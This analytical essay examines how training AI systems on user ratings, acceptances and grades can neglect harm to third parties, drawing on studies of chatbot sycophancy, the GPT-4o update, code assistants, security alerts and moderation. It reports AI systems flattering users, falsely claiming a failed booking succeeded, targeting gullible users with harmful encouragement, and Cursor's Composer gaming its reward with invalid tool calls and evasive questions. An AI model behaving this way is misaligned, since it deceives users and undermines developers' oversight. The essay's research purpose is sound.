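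Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the messages after criticism and 50% after affirmation. This may be because the affirming replies mentioned the other person less often and included less consideration of their point of view. A user who reads such a reply has even less reason to think about harm to the other person when rating it.

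The reported margin of error for the live chats implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant in the affirming group would have rated the chatbot higher than a random participant in the critical group about 59% of the time. Strong optimization can turn such a mild preference into a near-certain behavior, as the bottling example showed.

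Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so their experiments don't show how much the other people lost. In the live chats, nobody heard the other person's side, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. A chatbot that always criticizes would produce more apologies, including some from people who did nothing wrong. The experiments also had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from affirmation making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite.

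### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

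The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that look harmless when tested separately can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The honest reply still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. After all three, it trails by 0.2, and training starts to favor flattery.

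OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this decision was wrong.

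OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, to reduce the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

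The A/B tests were a weak check because they used much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who overlook a cost when their ratings train the model will probably overlook it again when their ratings evaluate it. The expert testers presumably had less to gain from the model's agreement, because they were examining its behavior rather than seeking support in a quarrel.

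OpenAI is cautious about how far the thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each of the changes "may have played a part". It adds that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable replies, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports results from training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would be the most direct test. The incident is good evidence that user approval can accompany a serious failure, but weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused it.

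Most of the dangers that OpenAI names, such as emotional over-reliance and worse mental health, fall on the user. Fueling someone's anger could also hurt other people, but OpenAI doesn't discuss that harm separately in its accounts. Its first remedy was to give long-term user satisfaction more weight, which could help with harms that eventually reach the user. In the example of the sister, this might lower the user's threshold for wanting a challenge to 50%, but it would not lower it to 20%, because the user's satisfaction would still leave out the sister's 3 units. OpenAI also decided to add sycophancy evaluations and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when users like the model. Those measures can take harm to other people into account if the evaluations' designers include it.

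### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

If users approve of bad advice only because they haven't felt its consequences yet, their ratings should fall once they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this in ratings of Anthropic's Claude.

The researchers used Claude to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a baseless theory about a coworker, pronounce a partner "toxic", or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than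 one conversation in a thousand. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of them.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues then looked at "actualized" cases, where the transcript contained evidence that the distortion had happened.

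| What the advice could distort | Ratings when there was potential | Ratings when there were signs that it happened | Do those signs include regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average | Not necessarily |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average | Always |
| Actions | Above average | Below average | Often |

Anthropic summarizes this by saying that users tend to rate such exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them, but the last column supports a narrower conclusion. To count as an actualized distortion of values, a conversation had to show both that the user adopted a value from Claude and that the user later regretted or disowned it, which excluded anyone who took Claude's moral advice and remained happy with it. People who complained about the advice would be expected to rate it poorly, so the classification itself produces part of the drop.

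For beliefs, the classification tends to select satisfied users. A user could qualify by saying that Claude had opened their eyes, if the new belief was false or unfounded. Users could also qualify by expressing regret, but most of those who qualified kept their new belief.

There is probably a real effect here too, because a false belief can keep someone from noticing the harm it caused. Someone who leaves a faithful partner after Claude wrongly confirms an affair will regard the breakup as a lucky escape rather than a loss, and asking for a rating later won't help while the belief lasts. Some users in this group sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and the group still rated its conversations favorably. So acting on bad advice isn't enough to lower a rating unless the user also sees that something went wrong.

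The data are consistent with users rating advice lower once they recognize its harm, but they don't establish that this happens. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and the analysis doesn't compare the same person's opinion before and after acting on the advice. It also misses people who regretted the advice and never came back to say so. A better test would ask users to rate advice immediately and again after acting on it.

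Even that test would measure only the harm to the user. The distorted beliefs were most often about other people's states of mind, and the value judgments were most often about people in the user's life. A wrong verdict could hurt these people, but none of them rated the conversation. The users' regrets were largely about themselves. They said a message "wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their intuition, often after someone had blocked or rejected them. If a cruel message had got the sender what they wanted, the ratings would not have recorded the harm to the person who received it.

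The study also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, and it did not count deliberate deception of others as distorted belief. These choices make sense for research on how AI affects its users, but they leave out some of the clearest cases of harm to third parties.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favored disempowering replies, as users did. They created 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each, a method called best-of-N selection. The share of selected replies that were disempowering stayed about the same regardless of how many replies were available. The AI grader that identified disempowering replies was noisy, which could hide a small effect. Still, this reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless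 replies, did not show the strong preference for disempowering replies that raw thumbs ratings would suggest. It also did little to discourage them.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

Experiments show that sensible users can fail to outvote the few who reward bad advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and generated their reactions.

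In one setting, users told the chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or being violent. Williams and colleagues made most of the users independent-minded and had them rate good advice highly. The rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging them to act on the urge. When only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

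Majority opinion doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot can give different people different answers. Suppose 98 users give a point for good advice and take one away for encouragement, and two do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns 96 points in total, but a chatbot that can recognize the two exceptions can earn 100 by encouraging only them. The chatbot in the experiment picked up cues from the users' descriptions, and the result held even when the descriptions didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

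The simulated ratings did not distinguish harm to the user from harm to others. Encouraging drug use mainly endangers the user, while encouraging theft or violence endangers someone else. The chatbot gets the same reward in both cases if the user is pleased.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This harms the user, who will presumably find out later. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the lying by using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Filtering worked better in some other settings.

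Mixing ordinary safety training into the process did little to prevent the harmful encouragement, even when it made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. With 2% gullible users, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on those tests.

No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can do to a model, but not how often people give them. The models are old and small by current standards, although the largest one tested, Gemma 2 27B, also became more harmful.

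### How much comes from preference data

Researchers have long suspected that human raters contribute to sycophancy. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 Anthropic paper that describes the behavior as "likely driven in part by human preference judgments". In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the judgments more closely and found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement than that description suggests.

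They took comparisons from three public datasets and had an AI grader rate each reply from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader also recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

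| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose between replies | Crowdworkers acting as users | Users of the site | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred reply more / equally / less agreeable | 35.5% / 39.6% / 24.9% | 28.4% / 51.8% / 19.8% | 15.8% / 69.8% / 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
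| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

With ties excluded, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which happens to match the estimate from Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The figure was about 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

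Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. A reward model could still overgeneralize from this feedback. If most claims in a dataset are valid, agreement will usually deserve a high score, and the reward model may then score agreement highly even when the claim is invalid.

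The last row covers users' mistaken claims about morality or relationships, so it is closest to the example of the sister. Chatbot Arena's voters, who wrote the prompts themselves, strongly preferred agreement. Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the prompts slightly preferred it, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned toward disagreement. We would expect this order if people dislike criticism most when it is aimed at them.

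As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. When a mistake would matter more, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers seem to have become more willing to accept a challenge, and the Chatbot Arena users less willing. But the grader's measure of stakes doesn't distinguish consequences for the user from consequences for others.

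The datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and replies, so the rater's position is only one possible explanation. Some categories may be small. If the 23.4-point gap came from barely more than the minimum of 100 comparisons, its margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Showing the same pairs of replies to the person who asked, to a stranger and to the sister would be a much cleaner test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these preferences, so their results don't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

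The researchers did find ways for sycophancy to grow without human raters. In one experiment, an AI model wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement outright, and those for social harmony favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with AI judges that followed these instructions, and matching versions with judges that favored the opposite of each value. The versions trained on the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce this effect. When they chose values at random, the rate rose for some and fell for others.

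Giving a chatbot information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the person asking raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The models received no further training between the two conditions, so feedback from the person asking could not have caused the increase.

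## Code suggestions and alarms: interruptions are felt, escaped defects are not

Programmers who use AI coding assistants rate them all day, mostly without meaning to. When the programmer pauses, an assistant such as GitHub Copilot suggests a few lines of code in gray text. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it, and the company behind the assistant can train on either response. A useless suggestion immediately wastes a few seconds of the programmer's time, but one with a hidden bug may cause somebody much more trouble months after the programmer accepted it.

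With code, the intervention is to withhold a suggestion. Interruptions and escaped defects are both reasons to withhold, whereas on the bottling line downtime is a reason to stop less often and escaped cracks a reason to stop more often. Programmers who ignore later defects will still reject suggestions that waste their time, but they will accept some that the software's maintainers or users would not have wanted.

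### When a suggestion is worth showing

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when a suggestion saves the programmer time. Let V be the time it takes to read the suggestion, L the time spent waiting for it, E the time spent editing it after accepting, and W the time it takes to write the code by hand. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected time with the suggestion is

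V + L + p × E + (1 − p) × W

Without the suggestion, the expected time is W. Showing it therefore saves time when

p > (V + L) / (W − E)

Suppose reading a code suggestion takes 3 seconds, waiting for it 1, editing it 10 and writing the code by hand 30. Showing the suggestion takes 4 seconds and accepting it saves 20, so it is worth showing if the chance of acceptance exceeds 4 / 20, or 20%.

Every term in the formula is the programmer's own time. To include defects, let D be the average number of extra seconds of work, by anyone, that an accepted suggestion later causes, compared with the code the programmer would have written. The denominator becomes W − E − D. If D is 10 seconds, the threshold doubles to 40%, and if D is more than 16 seconds, the suggestion isn't worth showing even to a programmer who is certain to accept it. An average of 10 seconds could come from one accepted suggestion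 in a thousand causing a bug that takes just under three hours to fix. If the assistant writes more reliable code than the programmer, D is negative and the threshold falls.

Mozannar and colleagues tested a simpler rule on records from 535 Microsoft programmers, who had accepted about a fifth of the 168,807 suggestions that Copilot showed them. The researchers could not predict the times well enough to use them, so their rule used only the predicted chance of acceptance. Hiding the suggestions least likely to be accepted would have removed 52.9% of the total, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

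In the test data, programmers accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. The filter would have hidden about 53, including nearly 5 that they accepted. The acceptance rate for the rest would have been about 38%. (The paper gives 45.6%, but its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.) The rate would have risen by more than two-thirds even though the code was no better and programmers would have accepted fewer suggestions in total. GitHub later built a minimal version of this filter into Copilot.

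A rejection is also weak evidence about the code, because someone who is busy thinking may ignore a good suggestion. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 21 programmers reported what they were doing when each suggestion appeared. Using these reports to help predict which suggestions were accepted raised accuracy from 62% to 84%.

Using predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions causes a different problem. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems and cut each one off at every point. When the model predicting acceptance also saw the first line or more of the solution, it gave its highest score to a fragment from the shortest fifth on more than 60 problems. On at least 40, it preferred the first token, which might be a single word. This may be because a short fragment contains less that could be wrong, but the model had learned only from Copilot's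 own suggestions, and if those were mostly short, that could explain part of the preference.

### Cursor's training on user responses

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, now trains its models continuously on user responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company first used this method for Tab, its autocomplete tool, and then for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor converts the responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for regressions. The company can release a new version about every five hours.

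In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is a better signal than whether the programmer accepted it, because by then the programmer has had some time to run the code. But an edit with an unnoticed bug also stays. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a defect that takes longer to surface can't lower the reward based on that feedback.

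Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as the one for reading files, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor responded by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

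Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward values, but an example with invented values shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 3 points, an edit that the user rejects loses 1, and a question earns nothing. If p is the chance that the user keeps an edit, editing has a positive expected reward when 3p exceeds 1 − p, so the model should edit whenever p is above 25%. If a kept edit earned nothing, the expected reward for editing would never be positive, and the model would do best by only asking questions. Under either reward, a kept edit with a hidden bug earns the same as a correct one.

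Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated environment, and that each attempt to exploit the reward amounts to a bug report. This is plausible for problems that users notice. Cursor could see the drop in editing on a chart, but an increase in hidden defects would not show up in the editing rate or the rate of kept edits.

### Who pays for defects in accepted code

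Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed AI-written code after it entered 6,299 public projects. They collected 302,579 commits, or saved sets of changes, that carried explicit signs of one of five AI assistants. They ran automated code checkers on the files before and after each commit, then checked whether any new problems were still in the project's latest version.

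Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Of these problems, 89.3% only made the code harder to maintain, 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security weaknesses. The assistants fixed slightly more maintenance problems than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security weaknesses as they fixed.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that people fix such problems early or not at all, though older and newer commits may differ in other ways. In one project, the assistant Devin used a variable it had never defined, which would crash the program whenever that code ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later, long after an hour of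 feedback would have ended.

These figures have no human baseline, so they don't show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code. In a sample the researchers inspected, about one in seven of the reported problems was a false alarm by the checkers. The commits also come mostly from tools that mark their output as AI-written, and single-line suggestions rarely leave such a mark.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Programmers on the Cursor projects added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high.

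Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. After adjusting for the size of the codebase, He and colleagues found a 9% increase in complexity but no clear effect on warnings. They estimated that complexity slows later work, but it would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost to speed. The increase was much smaller than that, so many programmers may have stopped using Cursor.

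The median project in this study had three contributors, and a quarter of the projects had at most one, so the programmer who accepted the code often had to maintain it and make any later repairs. Security weaknesses can also harm the software's users, who had no say in accepting the code.

The two studies show that code can pass an initial review and still create work later, but neither shows that training on acceptance made this more common. To find out, a company would have to train otherwise identical assistants with and without the acceptance reward and follow their code for months.

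### Security alerts graded by analysts

Security alerts more closely resemble the bottling line. In a security operations center, a team of analysts watches an organization's computers for intrusions. Software raises alerts and groups related ones into incidents for the analysts to investigate. The intervention is to raise or escalate an alert. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a missed intrusion harms the organization and anyone whose data it holds. Analysts probably feel some of that harm too, since they may be blamed or spend a long night on repairs.

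In *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe a Microsoft tool that learns from customers' grades of security incidents. They also released GUIDE, a collection of one million incidents from 6,100 organizations. Analysts grade an incident as a true positive, a false positive, or a benign positive (roughly, a real event that turned out to be harmless). Across 12 regions, 19% were true positives, 35% were false positives, and 46% were benign positives.

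Teams differ in which incidents they grade, and there is no standard definition of a benign positive. The training data include each organization's identity, so the model can learn a particular team's habits. When grades for the same incident conflict, the majority wins, and a tie counts as a true positive. The tie rule makes the labels slightly more cautious, whatever the analysts' own thresholds are.

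Freitas and Gharib report that the model rarely misclassified a true positive as one of the other two categories, but their 2.4% rate is a share of all 9,160 test incidents. Analysts had graded 1,149 of those incidents as true positives, and the model gave 220 of these, or 19%, a less serious grade. The 19% figure doesn't describe what customers see, because in actual use the tool gives a recommendation only when its confidence is fairly high, which covers 41% of incidents.

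Both percentages measure agreement with analysts. If an analyst dismisses a real intrusion, a model that also dismisses it is scored as correct. *SIR-Bench* (2026) cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts typically detect 85% to 90% of true attacks. At that rate, 10 to 15 of every 100 attacks reviewed would enter the training data as harmless. GUIDE can't show whether this happened, because the paper doesn't link the grades to later breaches.

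Giving misses more weight doesn't correct a wrong label. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tried an extreme weighting at a company whose analysts either dismiss or escalate each alert. An AI agent follows written instructions for sorting alerts, and another model revises the instructions after mistakes. The researchers accept a version of the instructions only if it escalates every alert that analysts had escalated in a set of 100. Of those versions, they choose the one that correctly closes the most false alarms. If none qualifies, people handle the alerts.

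On later alerts, the agent still caught every threat in three of four categories. In the fourth it caught 80.7%, compared with 49% to 58% for the rival self-improving methods. But one category had only five threats in the later test, so a perfect score there would be weak evidence. The rule treats one miss as worse than any number of false alarms, but it protects the company only from threats its analysts recognized. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect the company's tolerance for risk rather than a universal truth. In their design, people recheck a sample of the alerts the agent closed, which could reveal some mistakes.

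Customers can't grade an alert that never appeared. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that looks for malicious activity missed by existing alerts. Customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 80.1% correct, but their grades didn't show what the agent had missed.

To measure that, the researchers took 10 complex incidents, removed the alerts for one phase of the attack, and checked whether the agent could find the hidden activity. With GPT-5.4, 97% of the agent's alerts were correct on average, but it recovered only 66% of the hidden activity. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the test covers only activity that some detector had originally caught.

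Many incidents never get a final verdict. Microsoft's measurements, cited in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026), show that large organizations can face up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. The paper describes a tool for deciding which incidents to investigate first. Partly to avoid "sparse or biased operational signals", the tool scores incidents by how unusual their features are, with adjustments by security researchers.

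For testing, experts ranked the 20 most urgent incidents in each of 499 organizations' queues from GUIDE. The experts didn't have to clear those queues, so they had less reason to play down an incident. Their rankings are still judgments of urgency, not records of whether an attack succeeded. Microsoft has also built, but not turned on, a way for analysts to ask to see less of a signal. Six requests in a row would halve the signal's weight, and further requests would have no effect, so annoyed analysts couldn't silence it completely.

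### Exclusions that stay in force

Human rule writers can produce the same imbalance without any trained model. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an exclusion so that the rule ignores a particular circumstance. For example, one maintainer added an exclusion for an antivirus program upgrading itself.

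Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. By the paper's estimate, 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years later. They last about as long whether or not other rules in the collection cover the same technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that noise gives people an immediate reason to add an exclusion, but no one is responsible for removing it.

This is good evidence that people respond to false alarms more readily than they reconsider what they might miss when no alarm sounds. The study measures changes to rules rather than intrusions, and an exclusion can last for years because it was correct, so the results don't show how many attacks got through.

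### Hospital warnings and factory inspection

The same questions apply to other alarms. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, and a developer could train a model on doctors' responses to learn which warnings to hold back. In a factory, a camera system may flag a suspicious joint on a circuit board and leave an operator to decide whether the defect is real.

| | Security incident | Drug warning | Inspection flag |
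|---|---|---|---|
| What the label records | The analyst's grade | Whether the doctor overrode the warning | The operator's verdict |
| Who feels the interruption | The analyst | The doctor | The operator |
| Who bears most of a miss | The organization and people whose data it holds | The patient | The customer |
| What could reveal a miss | A later breach | A later injury or abnormal test | A returned or failed product |

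An override is an especially ambiguous label because it doesn't always mean the doctor thought the alarm was false. The doctor may instead have accepted the risk and ordered extra blood tests, or may not have read the warning. Doctors may also feel a miss much more than factory operators do, because they know the patient and may have to treat the injury. This depends on whether the patient comes back to the same doctor.

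If operators check only the boards that an inspection machine flags, their verdicts can reveal its false alarms but not the defects it missed. A similar problem arises when a model suppresses alarms of any kind. A doctor can't override a warning that never appears, so new data can't correct the model unless somebody checks a sample of the suppressed warnings.

Linking labels to outcomes would mean matching overrides to patients' later records, or operators' verdicts to returned products by serial number. Without that link, a high rate of overrides or "no defect" verdicts could mean that the alarms are poor, that people are discounting harm to others, or that real problems are rare.

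### When rare targets are easier to miss

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare. This low-prevalence effect could produce one-sided labels even if raters bore every cost themselves. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which participants looked for malicious emails without knowing how many to expect. Malicious emails made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total, and participants detected them less accurately at 1%.

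Some of this effect is optimal under signal detection theory, because the best criterion depends on probabilities as well as payoffs. Suppose a person distinguishes malicious emails from harmless ones with a sensitivity of 3, and both kinds of error are equally bad. A person using the best criterion would catch about 85% of attacks if 20% of emails were malicious, but only about 49% if 1% were.

That change in prevalence multiplies the odds against an attack by about 25. The bottling operator counts only a tenth of the customer's harm, which changes the payoff ratio by a factor of 10. Rarity can therefore shift a person's criterion further than a large harm that the person doesn't feel. People may also search less carefully when they expect to find nothing, which would reduce their sensitivity.

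Rarity explains labels from some stages of the process better than labels from others. Analysts graded 19% of Microsoft's incidents as true positives, close to the highest rate in the email experiment, so rarity probably had a modest effect on those labels. It could have a severe effect on labels for raw alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks.

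A miss rate alone can't show whether analysts miss attacks because attacks are rare or because the analysts don't bear the cost, since both raise their threshold for flagging an attack. A company could plant extra test attacks while leaving the analysts' stakes unchanged, which would show how much rarity matters. It could then keep the number of attacks fixed and vary how much of a missed attack's cost the analysts bear. The company would also know whether analysts had missed a planted attack without waiting for a breach.

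## Content moderation labels

When a social media company moderates posts, a false alarm is the removal of a harmless post, which its author loses. A missed harm is an abusive post that stays up, and the person it attacks has to live with it. The company can hear from both the author and the target within hours and train a classifier on what each of them does.

| Who | Cost they feel most | Signal | How it can become a label |
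|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Losing a post | Appeal | A successful appeal marks the post as allowed |
| Target | Abuse that stays up | Flag | An upheld flag marks the post as a violation |
| Moderator | A decision that an auditor overturns | Remove or keep | The decision itself is the label |
| Reader | A dull feed | Clicks, replies, time spent | The ranking system learns to predict engagement |
| Platform | Fines, lawsuits or lost use | Rules and settings | These determine how much the other signals count |

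Suppose wrongly removing a comment does 1 unit of harm and leaving abuse up does 4. The right threshold for removal is then a 20% chance of abuse. An author who feels only the loss of the comment would never want it removed, and a target who feels only the abuse would want it removed if there were any chance it was abusive. A moderator has little personal stake in either outcome but may still use the wrong threshold. If auditors count both errors equally, the moderator does best by removing a comment only when the chance of abuse is above 50%.

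Appeals and flags cover different posts. Authors can appeal only after a post is removed, so appeals reveal only wrongful removals. Readers can flag only posts that are still up, so flags reveal only harmful posts that moderators missed. A platform that makes it easy to appeal but hard to flag will mostly collect evidence that it removes too much.

### Flags for one's own side

People flag the same insult more often when it is aimed at their own group. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) reports five experiments in the United States. Four of them had 316 to 320 participants each, who read 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments about one side of a dispute and flagged those they would normally report. Half the participants read comments about their own side and half read comments about the other side, with little changed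 except the group's name.

| Dispute | Abuse flagged, own side | Abuse flagged, other side | Criticism flagged, own side | Criticism flagged, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

In the abortion experiment, participants were about 22% more likely to flag abuse of their own side. The paper's summary gives this effect, the largest, as 63% "more likely", but that figure is a ratio of odds.

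The table suggests that participants were no better at telling abuse from criticism when comments were about their own side. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about 1.8 to 2.1 for those comments and 2.4 to 2.6 for comments about the other side. These figures are rough because they pool all the participants and depend on very low rates of flagged criticism. But a lower threshold for flagging comments about their own side fits the figures much better than a better understanding of those comments does.

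The bias isn't universal. In the first experiment, Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46% of both. The comments were invented and didn't attack the participants personally, so the experiments test group loyalty more than the experience of being a target.

Even a modest bias would matter on a platform where one side outnumbers the other. Suppose 90% of a site's users are on one side of the abortion dispute, and everyone flags at the rates in the table. About 64% of readers would flag abuse of the majority, but only 55% would flag the same abuse of the minority. A classifier trained to predict flags would therefore be more likely to flag abuse of the majority.

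### Raters inside and outside the targeted group

Many companies and researchers train classifiers on toxicity ratings from paid annotators, most of whom don't belong to the group a post is about. Members of the targeted group don't consistently give higher ratings than outsiders, which suggests that ratings depend on more than whether the annotator feels the harm.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, five of them anti-Black. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive on average than white participants did (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations). The two groups did not differ clearly in how racist they thought the posts were.

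Beliefs predicted the ratings better than race did. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51). The racial gap would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.15, even if the two groups were the same size. Participants who believed that hate speech harms its targets rated the posts as more offensive (r = 0.45). That belief is probably the study's closest measure of how much raters feel an error's costs, and a person can hold it without ever being a target. These are correlations, and such beliefs often go together with political views and other attitudes.

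Sap and colleagues also tested posts in African American English, a dialect that classifiers often mistake for toxic language. They found no clear difference by race in how offensive raters found these posts, though they had expected white raters to find them more offensive. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist. The researchers compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of raters who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of raters who scored low, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

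*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a much larger comparison, found even smaller average gaps. The dataset had 382,500 annotations of 25,500 news comments. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and a control group of five raters who were neither judged each comment. The odds of rating a comment as more toxic were about 4% higher for LGBTQ raters than for the control group, while African American raters showed no clear difference. The gaps were wider for threats, where the odds were 22% higher for LGBTQ raters and 40% higher for African American raters. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control group to see an insult.

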